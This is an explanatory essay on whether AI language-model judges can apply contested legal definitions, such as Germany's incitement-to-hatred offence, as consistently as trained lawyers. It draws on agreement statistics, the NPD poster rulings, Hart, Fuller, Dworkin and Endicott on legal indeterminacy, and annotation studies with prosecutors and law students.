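# Can AI systems apply contested legal definitions as consistently as trained legal experts?

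## What it means to apply a legal definition consistently

Many laws restrict certain kinds of content, such as incitement to hatred, defamation, obscenity and non-consensual sexual images, and someone has to decide whether a particular post or picture fits the legal definition. Judges, prosecutors and human moderators have long done this work, and large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do some of it. A model used this way is called an LLM judge. It takes a text, image or action together with a stated rule and returns a verdict. Reddit, for example, has tested a tool in over 700 communities that uses language models to decide whether a post violates the "intent" of a community's rules. Moderators choose whether the tool flags a suspect post or removes it, according to Horne (2026), in *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules*.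 A legal definition is usually harder to apply than a community rule, and lawyers often disagree about the result.

Before the European elections of May 2019, for example, the far-right National Democratic Party (NPD) put up posters in Germany reading "Stop the invasion: Migration kills!" The mayor of Mönchengladbach ordered the party to remove them as incitement to hatred. Under the German Criminal Code's *Section 130 Incitement to hatred* (2018), a statement must meet several conditions, called legal elements, to count as the form of the offence at issue. It must be directed at a protected group, a part of the population, or a person because he or she belongs to one. It must insult, maliciously disparage or defame them, and in doing so attack their human dignity. It must also be of a kind that could disturb the public peace.

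The administrative court in Düsseldorf found every element of incitement present. According to its press release on the judgment, *Entfernung von Wahlwerbeplakaten der NPD war rechtmäßig* (2020), the poster branded all migrants as unlawful intruders, linked them wholesale to killings, and suggested that the state could not or would not protect Germans. A higher court in Münster agreed in 2021. But in August 2019 a judge in Giessen had decided that the same slogan was not incitement, on the grounds that it partly reflected reality. The broadcaster DW noted in *Court* (2019) that this judge had earlier spoken critically of immigration.

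In April 2023 Germany's Federal Administrative Court, the BVerwG (2023), overturned the Düsseldorf and Münster rulings. The slogan names migration, a process, and a reasonable public could take it as exaggerated criticism of government policy. German courts may punish an ambiguous statement only after they have ruled out, with reasons, the lawful readings that are not far-fetched, and the Münster judges had not done so. The BVerwG observed that they had set out the correct principles of interpretation but failed to apply them to the poster. The courts therefore reached opposite verdicts on the same poster, under the same statute and much the same doctrine.

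The slogan was a borderline case, meaning that competent people applying the rule can be expected to disagree about it. Such cases arise partly because of open texture, the possibility that a term with clear central uses gives no clear answer at the margins. They make it hard to test an LLM judge, because a test needs a reference label, which is the verdict that a study treats as correct when it scores a model or a person. A researcher who took the label from the latest ruling on the Mönchengladbach order would have written "incitement" in 2022 and "lawful" in 2024.

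Hate speech, defamation, obscenity and synthetic sexual imagery make good test cases. Hate speech depends on what words mean in context and which groups the law protects. Defamation requires deciding whether a statement is fact or opinion, and often balancing reputation against free speech. Obscenity, in American law, depends on community standards that no statute writes down. With synthetic sexual imagery, the decisive facts, such as whether the person shown consented, are usually not visible in the picture. Most of the research comparing models with lawyers is on hate speech, where there are several direct comparisons. There are some on defamation and few, if any, on obscenity or synthetic imagery.

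### Three meanings of consistency

Researchers have studied consistency in how people classify texts for decades. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, distinguishes three properties that people commonly call "consistency". *Stability* means that one rater reaches the same verdict when given the same material again. *Replicability* means that different raters, working independently from the same written instructions, reach the same verdict; for a lawyer, this is agreement with peers. *Accuracy* means that the verdicts match a trusted standard, which in law would be an authoritative answer such as a final judgment.

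Stability is the easiest of these to measure in a model. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, ran an identical prompt three times with the model's randomness set to zero and counted how often two of the verdicts differed. The same test works less well on a lawyer, who may remember the earlier answer.

A rater can be perfectly stable and still wrong. A filter that marks a post as incitement whenever it contains the word "kills" will always give the same verdict on the same post. But it would mark the NPD slogan as incitement, contrary to the final judgment, and it would miss "Still too few synagogues on fire", an example of punishable speech from the German dataset in *A Legal Approach to Hate Speech* (Zufall, Hamacher and colleagues, 2020). Two copies of the filter would always agree, so even perfect agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy, at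 least when they share a method. This matters for language models because several of them may have learned similar patterns from similar data.

A rater who changes verdicts from one day to the next cannot match a fixed standard every time, and will not agree reliably with colleagues. For this reason, Krippendorff treats replicability as stronger evidence than stability but weaker evidence than accuracy. He still recommends replicability as the usual measure because trusted standards are rarely available. Courts can provide such a standard in law, but most posts never come before one, and the final ruling on the NPD poster took almost four years. Most studies therefore have to rely on the judgments of a few experts, so it also matters how far those experts agree with one another.

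### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure agreement is to count the share of posts on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose that two lawyers, A and B, each classify the same 100 posts:

| | B: unlawful | B: lawful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A: unlawful** | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **A: lawful** | 2 | 88 | 90 |
| **Total** | 6 | 94 | 100 |

They agree on 4 + 88 = 92 posts, or 92%. That sounds high, but most of the posts are plainly lawful, and two people who labelled at random while rarely saying "unlawful" would agree most of the time as well. Chance-corrected agreement takes this into account. Its best-known form for two raters is Cohen's kappa (κ):

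κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement depends on how often each lawyer gives each verdict. A says "unlawful" for 10% of the posts and B for 6%. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "unlawful" on 0.10 × 0.06 = 0.6% of the posts and "lawful" on 0.90 × 0.94 = 84.6%, for a total of 85.2%. Hence κ = (0.92 − 0.852) / (1 − 0.852) = 0.068 / 0.148, or about 0.46. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. By the rule of thumb in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), values above 0.6 are acceptable and values above 0.8 are strong, so these two lawyers fall short of acceptable even though they agree on 92% of the posts.

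The rarity of unlawful posts explains most of the gap. If each lawyer had called 50 posts unlawful, with 46 of those in common, they would still have agreed on 92 posts, but chance agreement would have been only 50% and κ would have been 0.84. A third lawyer who never calls anything unlawful would agree with B on 94 of the 100 posts, more than A does, yet would have a κ of exactly 0 with B.

Many studies report Krippendorff's alpha (α) instead. It compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected if the labels bore no relation to the posts. Like κ, it is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, prefer α because it works for any number of raters, for ordered scales as well as yes-or-no labels, and for data with gaps. They also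 object that κ calculates expected agreement from each rater's own labelling habits, so a systematic difference between raters, such as A's greater readiness to say "unlawful", can raise κ. For the table above, α and κ are both 0.46.

Real data can be far more lopsided. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 write legal assessments of freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three senior law students then checked whether each assessment contained the four steps that the court itself follows: whether there was an interference with free expression, whether it had a basis in law, whether it served a legitimate aim, and whether it was necessary in a democratic society. The students disagreed on only 11 of 240 checks. Exact agreement was 97%, which is consistent with counting by pairs of students,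 but κ was 0.14. The steps were almost always present, so the students almost always said yes. The agreement and κ figures together imply a chance agreement of about 96%, which left the students very little room to do better than chance.

Raina and colleagues call the low κ a known artifact and rely on the raw agreement. Raw agreement fairly describes how often the students differed, but it is weaker evidence that they could reliably spot a missing step, because the sample contained very few. Statisticians disagree about how to treat such cases. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) sets out the view of Kilem Gwet, who thinks the usual estimate of chance agreement is wrong in principle, and the reply of Helena Kraemer and colleagues that high reliability is hard to reach in any very uniform population. Gwet's own coefficient stays high where κ drops sharply. In *BanTMedQA* (2026),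 a medical dataset whose two raters each said "agree" to 95% of the items, Gwet's coefficient is 0.894, while κ is −0.011. A reader who sees only one of these figures will be misled, so the raw agreement, the corrected figure and the share of positive cases should be reported together.

The students' 97% agreement was on whether a step of reasoning occurred in a text. It does not measure how often trained lawyers would agree on whether a state had breached the Convention.

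In the same study, judges agreed with one another without agreeing much with outsiders. Three LLM judges scored the thoroughness of each step from 1 to 5, as the students had done. The models agreed with one another (α = 0.41) much better than the students did (α = 0.09), but each model's scores correlated only weakly with the students' average (0.16 to 0.33). Raina and colleagues conclude that the models are consistent with a pattern of their own. This is probably right, though the students' scores were so noisy that no judge could have tracked them closely. Taking 0.09 at face value as the reliability of a single student, even a flawless judge's scores would be expected to correlate with the average of three students at only a little under 0.5. The average also reflects the opinion of peers rather than an authoritative answer.

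### Scoring against a reference label

Once a study has settled on reference labels, it treats them as correct and measures the other rater against them. Suppose B's verdicts in the table are the reference labels and A is an LLM judge. The model flagged 10 posts as unlawful and was right about 4 of them, so its *precision*, the share of flagged posts that are actually unlawful, is 0.40. The other 6 were lawful, and flagging them is called over-flagging. B labeled 6 posts unlawful and the model flagged 4 of those, so its *recall*, the share of unlawful posts that it flagged, is 0.67.

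A model can raise its recall by flagging nearly every post, or its precision by flagging only the most blatant ones. The F1 score discourages both by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here is 0.50. The model's F1 score for the lawful posts is much higher, at 0.96. *Macro F1* is the plain average of the scores for the two classes, in this case 0.73. Because macro F1 counts the rare class as much as the common one, it is low for a model that never flags a post. Such a model would be right on 94% of the posts in the table, but its macro F1 would be only 0.48.

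These figures are realistic for hate speech. Zufall and colleagues deliberately sought punishable posts, but only 40 of the 1,006 posts in their experiments were punishable. A program that called every post lawful would have been correct 96% of the time. Of 425 tweets that an earlier project had labelled abusive or insulting, fewer than 1% were punishable.

Precision and recall also depend on whose verdicts are used as the reference. If A's verdicts were the reference labels and B were the model, precision would be 0.67 and recall 0.40, and a judge that had looked too eager to flag would now look too lax. Public claims about moderation have the same problem. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* that Meta says its newer AI systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more actual violations, while employees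 complain that the systems miss nuance and take down posts that should stay up. Both could be true if the people who supplied the reference labels read the rules much as the systems do.

A policy-following evaluation tests whether a model's behaviour or labels comply with a written rule. Weng and colleagues describe several such evaluations for AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) in which an LLM judge, rather than a person, supplies the reference label. The judge reads a record of the agent's actions alongside a safety policy, and its verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" is treated as the correct answer.

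## Why a legal definition can leave a case undecided

Scoring a verdict against a reference label assumes that the case has a right answer. If it does, at least one lawyer is wrong when two competent lawyers disagree about a post. Legal philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether every case has a right answer, often using the example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park.

### The core and the penumbra

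In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that general words must have some standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use them to lay down rules. He called these instances the core of settled meaning. Around the core is a "penumbra" of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances but lack others.

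Logic cannot settle a case in the penumbra. It shows what follows once someone has classified a toy car as a vehicle, but the wording of the rule does not determine that classification. Hart thought a sensible judge would decide in light of the rule's social aims, so the decision need not be arbitrary. A poor judge would treat some features of an ordinary car, such as running on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, as the definition for every purpose. That judge would have to ban electric toy cars and let bicycles in.

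For Hart, a lawyer who denies that a car is a vehicle is wrong, but two lawyers who disagree about roller skates may both know the law, because existing law does not settle whether roller skates are vehicles. One may have better reasons than the other, but those reasons concern what the rule ought to cover.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart called this feature of rules open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann had asked what we should say about an apparent cat that grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. "Cat" is not vague in daily use, but nobody has a rule for such a creature. Waismann argued that even a term that looks precise may turn out to be vague when something unforeseen happens. For example, a law against publishing an intimate "photograph" of someone might have raised few doubts until software could produce such a picture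 without a camera.

Endicott (1997), in *The Use of Vague Language in Law and Adjudication*, thinks that the difference between open texture and vagueness has no consequences for legal theory, since the law has plenty of actual vagueness. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. The separation matters in law because a case may be hard either because the rule is unclear or because nobody knows what happened.

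Lon Fuller of Harvard disputed the idea that a rule's words have a core meaning that settles some cases. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958), he imagined local patriots wanting to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. A truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but Fuller held that nobody could know whether a ban on vehicles in the park covered this one without asking what the ban was for (Schauer, 2008, *Vehicles in the Park*).

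Fuller's second example is a statute that fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. At 3 a.m., a passenger waiting for a delayed train nods off sitting upright. Another man settles down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the passenger has slept, yet Fuller suggests that a judge could fine the other man and still be faithful to the statute. Fuller thinks some cases are easy because the rule covers them however one states its purpose. For example, a noisy car must stay out of the park whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety.

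If Fuller is right, a lawyer who mistakes the purpose of a rule is wrong even if his reading fits the dictionary. But knowing the purpose does not always settle the case. In *Garner v Burr*, an English case of 1951, Lawrence Burr had fitted iron wheels to a chicken coop and pulled it down a road behind his tractor. It was an offence to use a "vehicle" on the road without pneumatic tyres. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not consider the coop a vehicle. The appeal court held that it was one for the purposes of the Act, which was meant partly to protect road surfaces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* suggests that the courts gave different weight to the principles that judges should pursue Parliament's purposes and that criminal liability should be clearly spelled out. Both courts could accept these principles and still disagree about whether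 the coop was a vehicle.

### Whether hard cases have right answers

Ronald Dworkin thought that almost every legal question has a right answer, even when lawyers cannot agree on it. His example in *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) is a statute that makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The public is divided on whether Sunday contracts are sacrilegious, and few legislators had thought about it. Lawyers nonetheless talk as if the contract must be either valid or not valid. Dworkin compares this with whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower. Historians may never know, but it does not follow that there is no answer.

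Dworkin argues that a vague word in a statute, such as "sacrilegious", need not make the law vague, because lawyers also have principles for deciding what effect vague words should have. One possible principle is that a vague statute changes the law only in cases it indisputably covers. Tom's contract would then be valid because the statute does not clearly cover it. The BVerwG relied on a similar default when it favored the lawful readings of the NPD slogan.

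Dworkin holds that a claim about the law is true if the best justification of the settled law supports it more than its opposite. He judges a justification by its fit, meaning how much of the settled law someone who accepted it would have enacted, and by its political morality, meaning how well it captures the rights people really have. In a modern legal system, with many statutes and precedents, he expects ties to be so rare as to be "exotic". On this view, when two competent lawyers disagree, at least one is almost always wrong, though perhaps nobody can prove which.

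Whether a legal definition can leave a case undecided depends a good deal on whether moral questions have right answers. Guest (2016), in *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis*, accepts that Dworkin's legal theory requires them to have right answers, and defends the idea that they do. A moral sceptic can compare interpretations only by how well they fit existing law, which makes ties more likely.

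Endicott gives the best argument on the other side. It starts from an old paradox. A bald man who grows one hair is still bald, but if that is always true, a man with 150,000 hairs is bald too. There is no sharp boundary between the clear cases and the borderline ones, since one hair does not seem to turn a clear case into a borderline one. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness. It is a problem for Dworkin's default because a judge who applies a statute only to its undisputed core still has to find where the core ends.

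Dworkin anticipated this. He argued that if every statement is true, false or neither, then it is always either true or not true that a contract is sacrilegious, and the default applies whenever it is not true. He admitted that a judge might still be unsure which side of the line a contract was on, but thought this was a problem for people who believe that some statements are neither true nor false. Endicott replies that there are no such lines. This seems right as a description of what judges face. The German default also has an unclear boundary, since one court may take seriously a reading that another finds far-fetched.

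Endicott also concludes that judges cannot always treat like cases alike. A 1994 British statute, for example, gives the police powers over outdoor parties whose amplified music is likely to cause "serious distress" to people living nearby. In a long series of parties, each imperceptibly quieter than the one before, the first could be plainly covered and the last plainly not. If every party gets a yes-or-no verdict, somewhere in the series two parties that sound the same must get different verdicts. Even a faultless judge would therefore fail a test that required the same verdict for every pair of nearly identical cases. A judge who gives different verdicts on the same party is still at fault.

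Judges must still decide these cases, and Endicott regards resolving disputes as a judicial duty separate from applying the law. A final judgment may therefore create an answer that did not exist before. That judgment is a sound reference label for later cases, but a lawyer who predicted the opposite before it was issued did not necessarily make a mistake.

The philosophical dispute matters less for grading verdicts than it first appears, because Dworkin does not claim that the right answers he believes in can be demonstrated. When two experts disagree, a researcher cannot conclude that both are right, but has no good grounds for treating either verdict as the correct answer.

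### How much the law leaves open

In the 1980s, some American scholars in the critical legal studies movement went much further than Hart or Endicott, arguing that a judge can justify any result in any case. Solum (1987) answered with an easy case in *On the Indeterminacy Crisis*. The article's first paragraph does not slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and no lawyer would accept a ruling that it did.

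Solum compares two sets of results, those a court could conceivably reach and those consistent with the legal materials. The law is determinate in a case if only one result is consistent with the materials, and indeterminate if every conceivable result is. It is underdeterminate if the materials rule out some results but leave a choice among others. For instance, the US Constitution requires a president to be at least 35. One critic argued that the underlying principle might be maturity, so a court could let a precocious 34-year-old take office. Solum replies that even this reading would exclude an immature eleven-year-old. In his view, even the hardest cases are underdeterminate rather than indeterminate.

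When the only possible verdicts are "lawful" and "unlawful", either one of them is acceptable or both are, so there is no middle category. The law still limits the reasons a court can give. The Legal Theory Lexicon's *Indeterminacy* (2004) counts the content of a court's opinion as part of the outcome. Perhaps a court could reasonably have found the NPD poster either lawful or unlawful, but it could not reasonably have based either verdict on the poster's typeface. Someone can therefore reach a defensible verdict through mistaken reasoning, and a label that records only the verdict won't show the error.

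Legal indeterminacy, in the broader sense that fits yes-or-no verdicts, means that the law and the known facts do not determine which verdict is right. It is probably more common in court than elsewhere. As the Lexicon points out, people tend to settle disputes when the law is clear, so more of the disputes that reach court are doubtful. A test built from litigated cases is therefore likely to contain more open questions than a random sample of posts.

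### Five sources of disagreement

Lawyers may disagree about whether a definition applies for at least five reasons:

- A term is vague. German law punishes people who "maliciously disparage" a protected group, but no sharp line separates this from harsh criticism.
- A standard refers to an audience. The Miller test for obscenity in the United States depends partly on the standards of a community.
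- The decision requires a balancing of rights. A German court may have to weigh the dignity of a group against a speaker's freedom of expression.
- A fact is missing from the material. An intimate picture does not show whether the person in it agreed to its publication.
- Authorities conflict. In 2022 a German lawyer could cite a Münster ruling that the NPD slogan was incitement and a Giessen ruling that it was not.

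Several of these can affect one offence. *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (von Cossel, 2026) ranks the elements of one form of incitement to hatred by how open they are to interpretation. The statute lists the protected national, racial, religious and ethnic groups, though even these have unclear boundaries. "Sections of the population" is less definite. Whether a statement attacks a group in the required way is the most open element, because deciding it involves balancing rights. Two lawyers who disagree about a post may therefore agree about most elements of the offence.

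Unlike the other four reasons, a missing fact creates uncertainty about the case, not about the law. Suppose that a statute forbids publishing an intimate picture without the subject's consent. The law is clear whether or not she consented, but the picture does not show whether she did. Solum makes the same point about hypothetical cases. Walking a dog does not violate antitrust law, and if a critic has to invent extra facts to make it a violation, only the description of the case was incomplete. In a 1902 definition quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce similarly attributed the uncertainty of a vague statement to the speaker's habits of language, not to "any ignorance of the interpreter".

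A simple check is to supply the missing fact and ask the lawyers again. If they now agree, the law was clear. If they still disagree, for example about whether the subject's agreement to show the picture to one friend counts as consent, the term is vague as well. Some experimental evidence supports treating missing facts and vague terms separately. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chen and Zhang (2023) found that extra context helped with an individual rater's uncertainty, while deliberation helped with disagreement between raters.

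Courts also have rules for facts that cannot be established. In a criminal trial, the prosecution normally has to prove each element, so if it cannot prove an essential fact, the defendant is acquitted. The court can then reach a verdict without knowing what happened. Moderators and LLM judges that must answer yes or no need a similar rule. Without one, two of them may disagree only because they guessed differently about a missing fact.

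### Rules, standards and the limits of vagueness

Lawmakers can reduce disagreement by writing rules instead of standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour, specifies in advance what is allowed. A standard sets a general requirement, such as driving at a reasonable speed, and leaves whoever decides the case to judge what meets it. Rules are easier to apply consistently, but they can produce silly results, since 50 may be too fast in fog and needlessly slow on an empty road.

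Even precise rules leave some cases undecided. Endicott's example is an Ontario regulation that forbade people in certain areas to take a bullfrog unless its tibia was at least five centimetres long. The drafters avoided vague words like "large", but they did not say what happens if one tibia is longer than five centimetres and the other is shorter, or how to measure a curved tibia that is four centimetres long with a ruler but six with a tape.

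A provision may also look like a rule but work as a standard. Solum cites Duncan Kennedy's example from contract law, where courts may cancel a contract over a shared mistake about the "substance" of the deal but not about a "mere quality". Kennedy thought judges were using these words to decide which party should fairly bear the loss.

Legislators often choose open terms deliberately. According to Dong and colleagues, such terms can adapt to new technology, leave discretion to judges and agencies, and let politicians agree on a broad goal while putting off arguments about details. In speech law, open terms also help prevent evasion, because people can easily get around a list of banned words. The evidence for the political benefit is mixed at best. In two large online discussions that Dong and colleagues examined, more ambiguous proposals did not attract broader support. Ambiguity seemed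 to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. However, the participants were members of the public responding to short statements, not legislators bargaining over a bill.

The U.S. Constitution limits how vague a criminal law can be. Under the void-for-vagueness doctrine, courts can strike down a statute that leaves ordinary people to guess at what it forbids. Such a statute is also easier for officials to enforce selectively. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by.

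The vagueness doctrine does not require a statute to settle every case. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), the Supreme Court explained that a law is vague if nobody can tell what the incriminating fact is, not merely because that fact may be hard to prove. A law that depends on consent can therefore be valid even if consent is often hard to prove, and a valid law may still have many borderline cases.

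## Hate speech: how far trained lawyers agree

Few researchers have measured how often legally trained people disagree about a hate speech law. Published figures for chance-corrected agreement range from 0.19, among three annotators with legal or criminological training who applied Greek law, to 0.79, among German prosecutors. The reason for this gap matters when judging a model, because agreement with experts at κ = 0.4 would look poor compared with the prosecutors' figure but fairly good compared with the annotators'.

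### Prosecutors and laypeople under one statute

The higher figure comes from a preliminary study that Zufall and colleagues ran before building their German dataset. They asked prosecutors from one of Germany's two cybercrime prosecution centres which of 156 posts were punishable as incitement to hatred under section 130 of the Criminal Code. Because prosecutors must open an investigation for every punishable post they are shown, the study used unpublished posts written by volunteers. The volunteers had read real examples and were told to write something that would presumably count as incitement against one of the groups on a list. The prosecutors received no guidelines and relied on their training and experience.

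Two groups of laypeople judged the same posts. One group had only the text of the statute. The other used decomposition, which splits a legal definition into elements that are decided separately. Its members answered questions such as whether the post mentioned a group and whether it called for violence, and their answers determined the verdict.

Zufall and colleagues present the results in a chart and describe agreement as high for the prosecutors and very low for the statute-only group. *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?*, a later paper by Ludwig, Zesch and Zufall that used 150 of the posts, gives the numbers. κ was 0.79 for the three prosecutors, 0.48 for the two laypeople who used decomposition, and 0.31 for the three who had only the statute. The lay figures appear to measure agreement with the prosecutors, not among the laypeople, because Ludwig and colleagues list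 them as classification scores alongside those of computer programs.

The posts were evidently not so blatant that anyone could classify them. Among other things, the laypeople lacked the case law, which Zufall, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out in *Operationalizing the legal concept of 'Incitement to Hatred' as an NLP task*, an earlier version of the study. Section 130 protects "sections of the population". On their reading of the cases, this includes refugees, disabled people and even judges. It excludes women and Germans, because each forms a majority, and "the left", because the term is too vague. Nobody could work this out from the words of the statute. The decomposed questions came with definitions of this kind, so the rise from 0.31 to 0.48 may be due as much to the added doctrine as to the decomposition. Different people also did the two tasks, and there were only five people in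 all.

The earlier version also compared a fully qualified lawyer with two laypeople on about 100 posts, with all three answering the decomposed questions. The lawyer's κ with the two laypeople was 0.66 and 0.58 on whether a post was punishable, 0.64 and 0.74 on whether it called for violence, and only 0.39 and 0.00 on whether it incited hatred. The zero may only mean that one layperson never used the label, but lower agreement on incitement makes sense. A call for violence usually contains a word like "burn" or "hunt", whereas German courts define incitement to hatred as encouraging a hostile attitude that goes beyond mere rejection or contempt. Any one of the prohibited acts is enough for the offence, so two raters can agree that a post is punishable while disagreeing about why.

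For the published version, the researchers replaced the German definition with the European Union's minimum standard for all member states, which does not protect "foreigners" or "refugees" as such. Agreement on whether a post was punishable ranged from 0.33 to 0.43, even though agreement on the group and the conduct ranged from 0.52 to 0.70. Zufall and colleagues conclude that people agree on the facts but disagree on the interpretation. Another possible reason is that the narrower definition left very few punishable posts, so a few disagreements could lower κ a lot. Either way, the choice of legal definition seems to affect how well people agree.

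### The same tweets under three laws

*Hate Speech According to the Law* (Korre, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) tested this more directly by having the same annotators judge the same tweets under different laws. The three annotators were a doctoral candidate in criminal law, a master's student in criminology and a graduate with a master's degree in European law. Each judged whether 100 hateful English tweets, from a dataset about immigrants and women, were prosecutable under Greek, Italian and UK law. The work took about ten hours, including three spent reading and summarizing the laws. The annotators also had to consult further legal material and look up slang, abbreviations and hashtags.

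The table shows how many of the three annotators considered each tweet prosecutable. The rows from "Total 'yes' votes" to "Average agreement between pairs" follow from the counts above them.

| | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three "yes" votes | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Two "yes" votes | 16 | 16 | 11 |
| One "yes" vote | 32 | 17 | 22 |
| No "yes" votes | 48 | 58 | 59 |
| Total "yes" votes (of 300) | 76 | 76 | 68 |
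| Tweets on which all three agreed | 52 | 67 | 67 |
| Average agreement between pairs | 68% | 78% | 78% |
| Average κ | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.43 |

The rarity of "yes" votes cannot explain why the annotators agreed more under one law than the other, because they voted "yes" equally often under Greek and Italian law, in 76 of 300 votes (25.3%). If each had voted "yes" at random at that rate, any two of them would be expected to agree on 0.253² + 0.747² = 62.2% of the tweets under either law.

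When all three annotators agree, all three pairs agree, and when they split two to one, one of the three pairs does. Actual agreement between pairs therefore averaged 52 + 48/3 = 68% under Greek law and 67 + 33/3 = 78% under Italian law. The formula for κ then gives (0.68 − 0.622) / (1 − 0.622), or about 0.15, for Greek law and 0.42 for Italian law. The averages that Korre and colleagues report differ slightly because they allow for each annotator's own voting rate.

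The annotators were thus equally willing to call tweets prosecutable under both laws, but they agreed less on which ones under Greek law. Of the 52 tweets that at least one annotator considered prosecutable under Greek law, all three agreed on only 4. Under Italian law, all three agreed on 9 of 42.

The wording of the Greek statute suggests two possible explanations. The statute punishes incitement only if the incitement endangers both public order and the life, physical integrity and freedom of the targeted people. A tweet alone gives little evidence of such danger, and neither the Italian provisions nor the main British ones contain this condition. The Greek statute also protects people defined by "gender identity", while the Italian law covers only racial, ethnic, national and religious grounds. If the annotators differed over whether attacks on women are based on gender identity, they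 would have disagreed on a whole category of tweets. Korre and colleagues collected verdicts on whole tweets, not on each element of the legal definition, so their figures cannot confirm either explanation.

Korre and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the requirement that a post incite violence, which is hard to judge without context. But the Greek statute also covers incitement to hatred, the British statute covers stirring up racial hatred, and the Italian statute covers propaganda based on ideas of racial superiority. An annotator who required incitement to violence would have applied a stricter test than the statutes do.

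The language models of the time did not do well on these tweets. Under Italian law, the best set-up of Qwen2, a small Chinese model, was off by an average of 0.57 steps on a four-step scale, compared with 0.76 for answering "not prosecutable" every time.

### Why the prosecutors agreed so much more

The invented German posts may have been easier to classify than real ones. Someone who sets out to write incitement to hatred is likely to name a group and say what should happen to it, while many real tweets depend on slang and current events. But there is some evidence that prosecutors agree on real comments too. In *A Novel Dataset for Classifying German Hate Speech Comments with Criminal Relevance* (Kums, Meyer and colleagues, 2025), six prosecutors from a central cybercrime office classified 351 comments from a collection drawn mostly from Twitter. The paper reports that they were unanimous.

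The six prosecutors' reported agreement on all 351 comments is hard to accept as a measure of independent agreement. Kums and colleagues do not say whether each prosecutor labelled every comment alone. If the prosecutors did, they agreed far more often than any other group described here. The categories were also broad. One combined incitement to hatred with four other offences, including threats and the approval of crimes, so prosecutors could agree on the category while disagreeing about the offence.

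Legal education alone does not fully explain how far people agree. In the study by Korre and colleagues, the doctoral candidate in criminal law was the closest to a specialist, but under all three laws agreed less with each of the other two people than they did with each other. Differences in education also cannot explain why the same three people agreed much more on Italian law than on Greek law.

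Law students with good guidance can agree fairly well. In *Legally Enforceable Hate Speech Detection for Public Forums* (Luo, Bhambhoria and colleagues, 2023), ten students with an average of two years of law school judged 488 online posts in a first round. At least three students judged each post and chose between "violates", "does not violate" and "unclear". Their agreement (α) was 0.623. If individual votes were distributed roughly like the majority verdicts, two students judging the same post would disagree about 7% of the time.

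The students had a document with definitions, examples and case law, and a law professor supervised the project. The question also made agreement easier, because a post counted as a violation if it breached any of eleven definitions. These came from two sections of the Canadian Criminal Code, four provincial and territorial human rights codes and the policies of five social media platforms. If one student thought a post breached the Criminal Code and another thought it breached Reddit's rules, they would still have counted as agreeing in the calculation of α.

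The students applied the legal definition strictly, finding violations by majority verdict in only 22 posts, with another 28 unclear. In one post labelled as hate speech in an earlier dataset, the writer asked how anyone could give a loan to "someone who can be deported at will". Luo and colleagues class this as discrimination but not hate speech in the legal sense, which requires directly insulting, dehumanizing or humiliating someone over a protected characteristic. GPT-4, the best of the models they tested in 2023, had a macro F1 of only 0.41 across the three labels.

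Shared practice probably explains more than education does. Prosecutors in one office handle similar reports, follow the same court decisions and can ask one another about difficult cases. Kums and colleagues provide some support for this. After a workshop with prosecutors, they wrote guidelines and gave them to two groups, each made up of three students and academic staff. Before the members discussed their answers, κ was 0.61 in one group and 0.81 in the other, as high as among Zufall's prosecutors. People with detailed shared instructions can apparently agree at that level without being prosecutors.

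Agreement also seems to depend on the kind of offence. If Kums and colleagues list their results in a consistent order, the unlawful comments were mostly incitement and insults in the group with the lower κ, and mostly Nazi slogans and other banned symbols in the group with the higher κ. "Heil Hitler" is always an offence in Germany, so for much of the second group's material, the task was close to checking comments against a list.

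Lawyers who agree because their office has a shared practice may not agree with lawyers elsewhere. The judges in Düsseldorf, Münster and Giessen were all fully trained in German law, but they sat in different courts and disagreed about the NPD slogan.

Korre's annotators read the Greek and Italian provisions in English translation. They agreed about as well on the translated Italian law as on the UK law in its original English, so translation alone probably doesn't explain their disagreement. They may have agreed less under all three laws because they lacked experience with how courts apply them.

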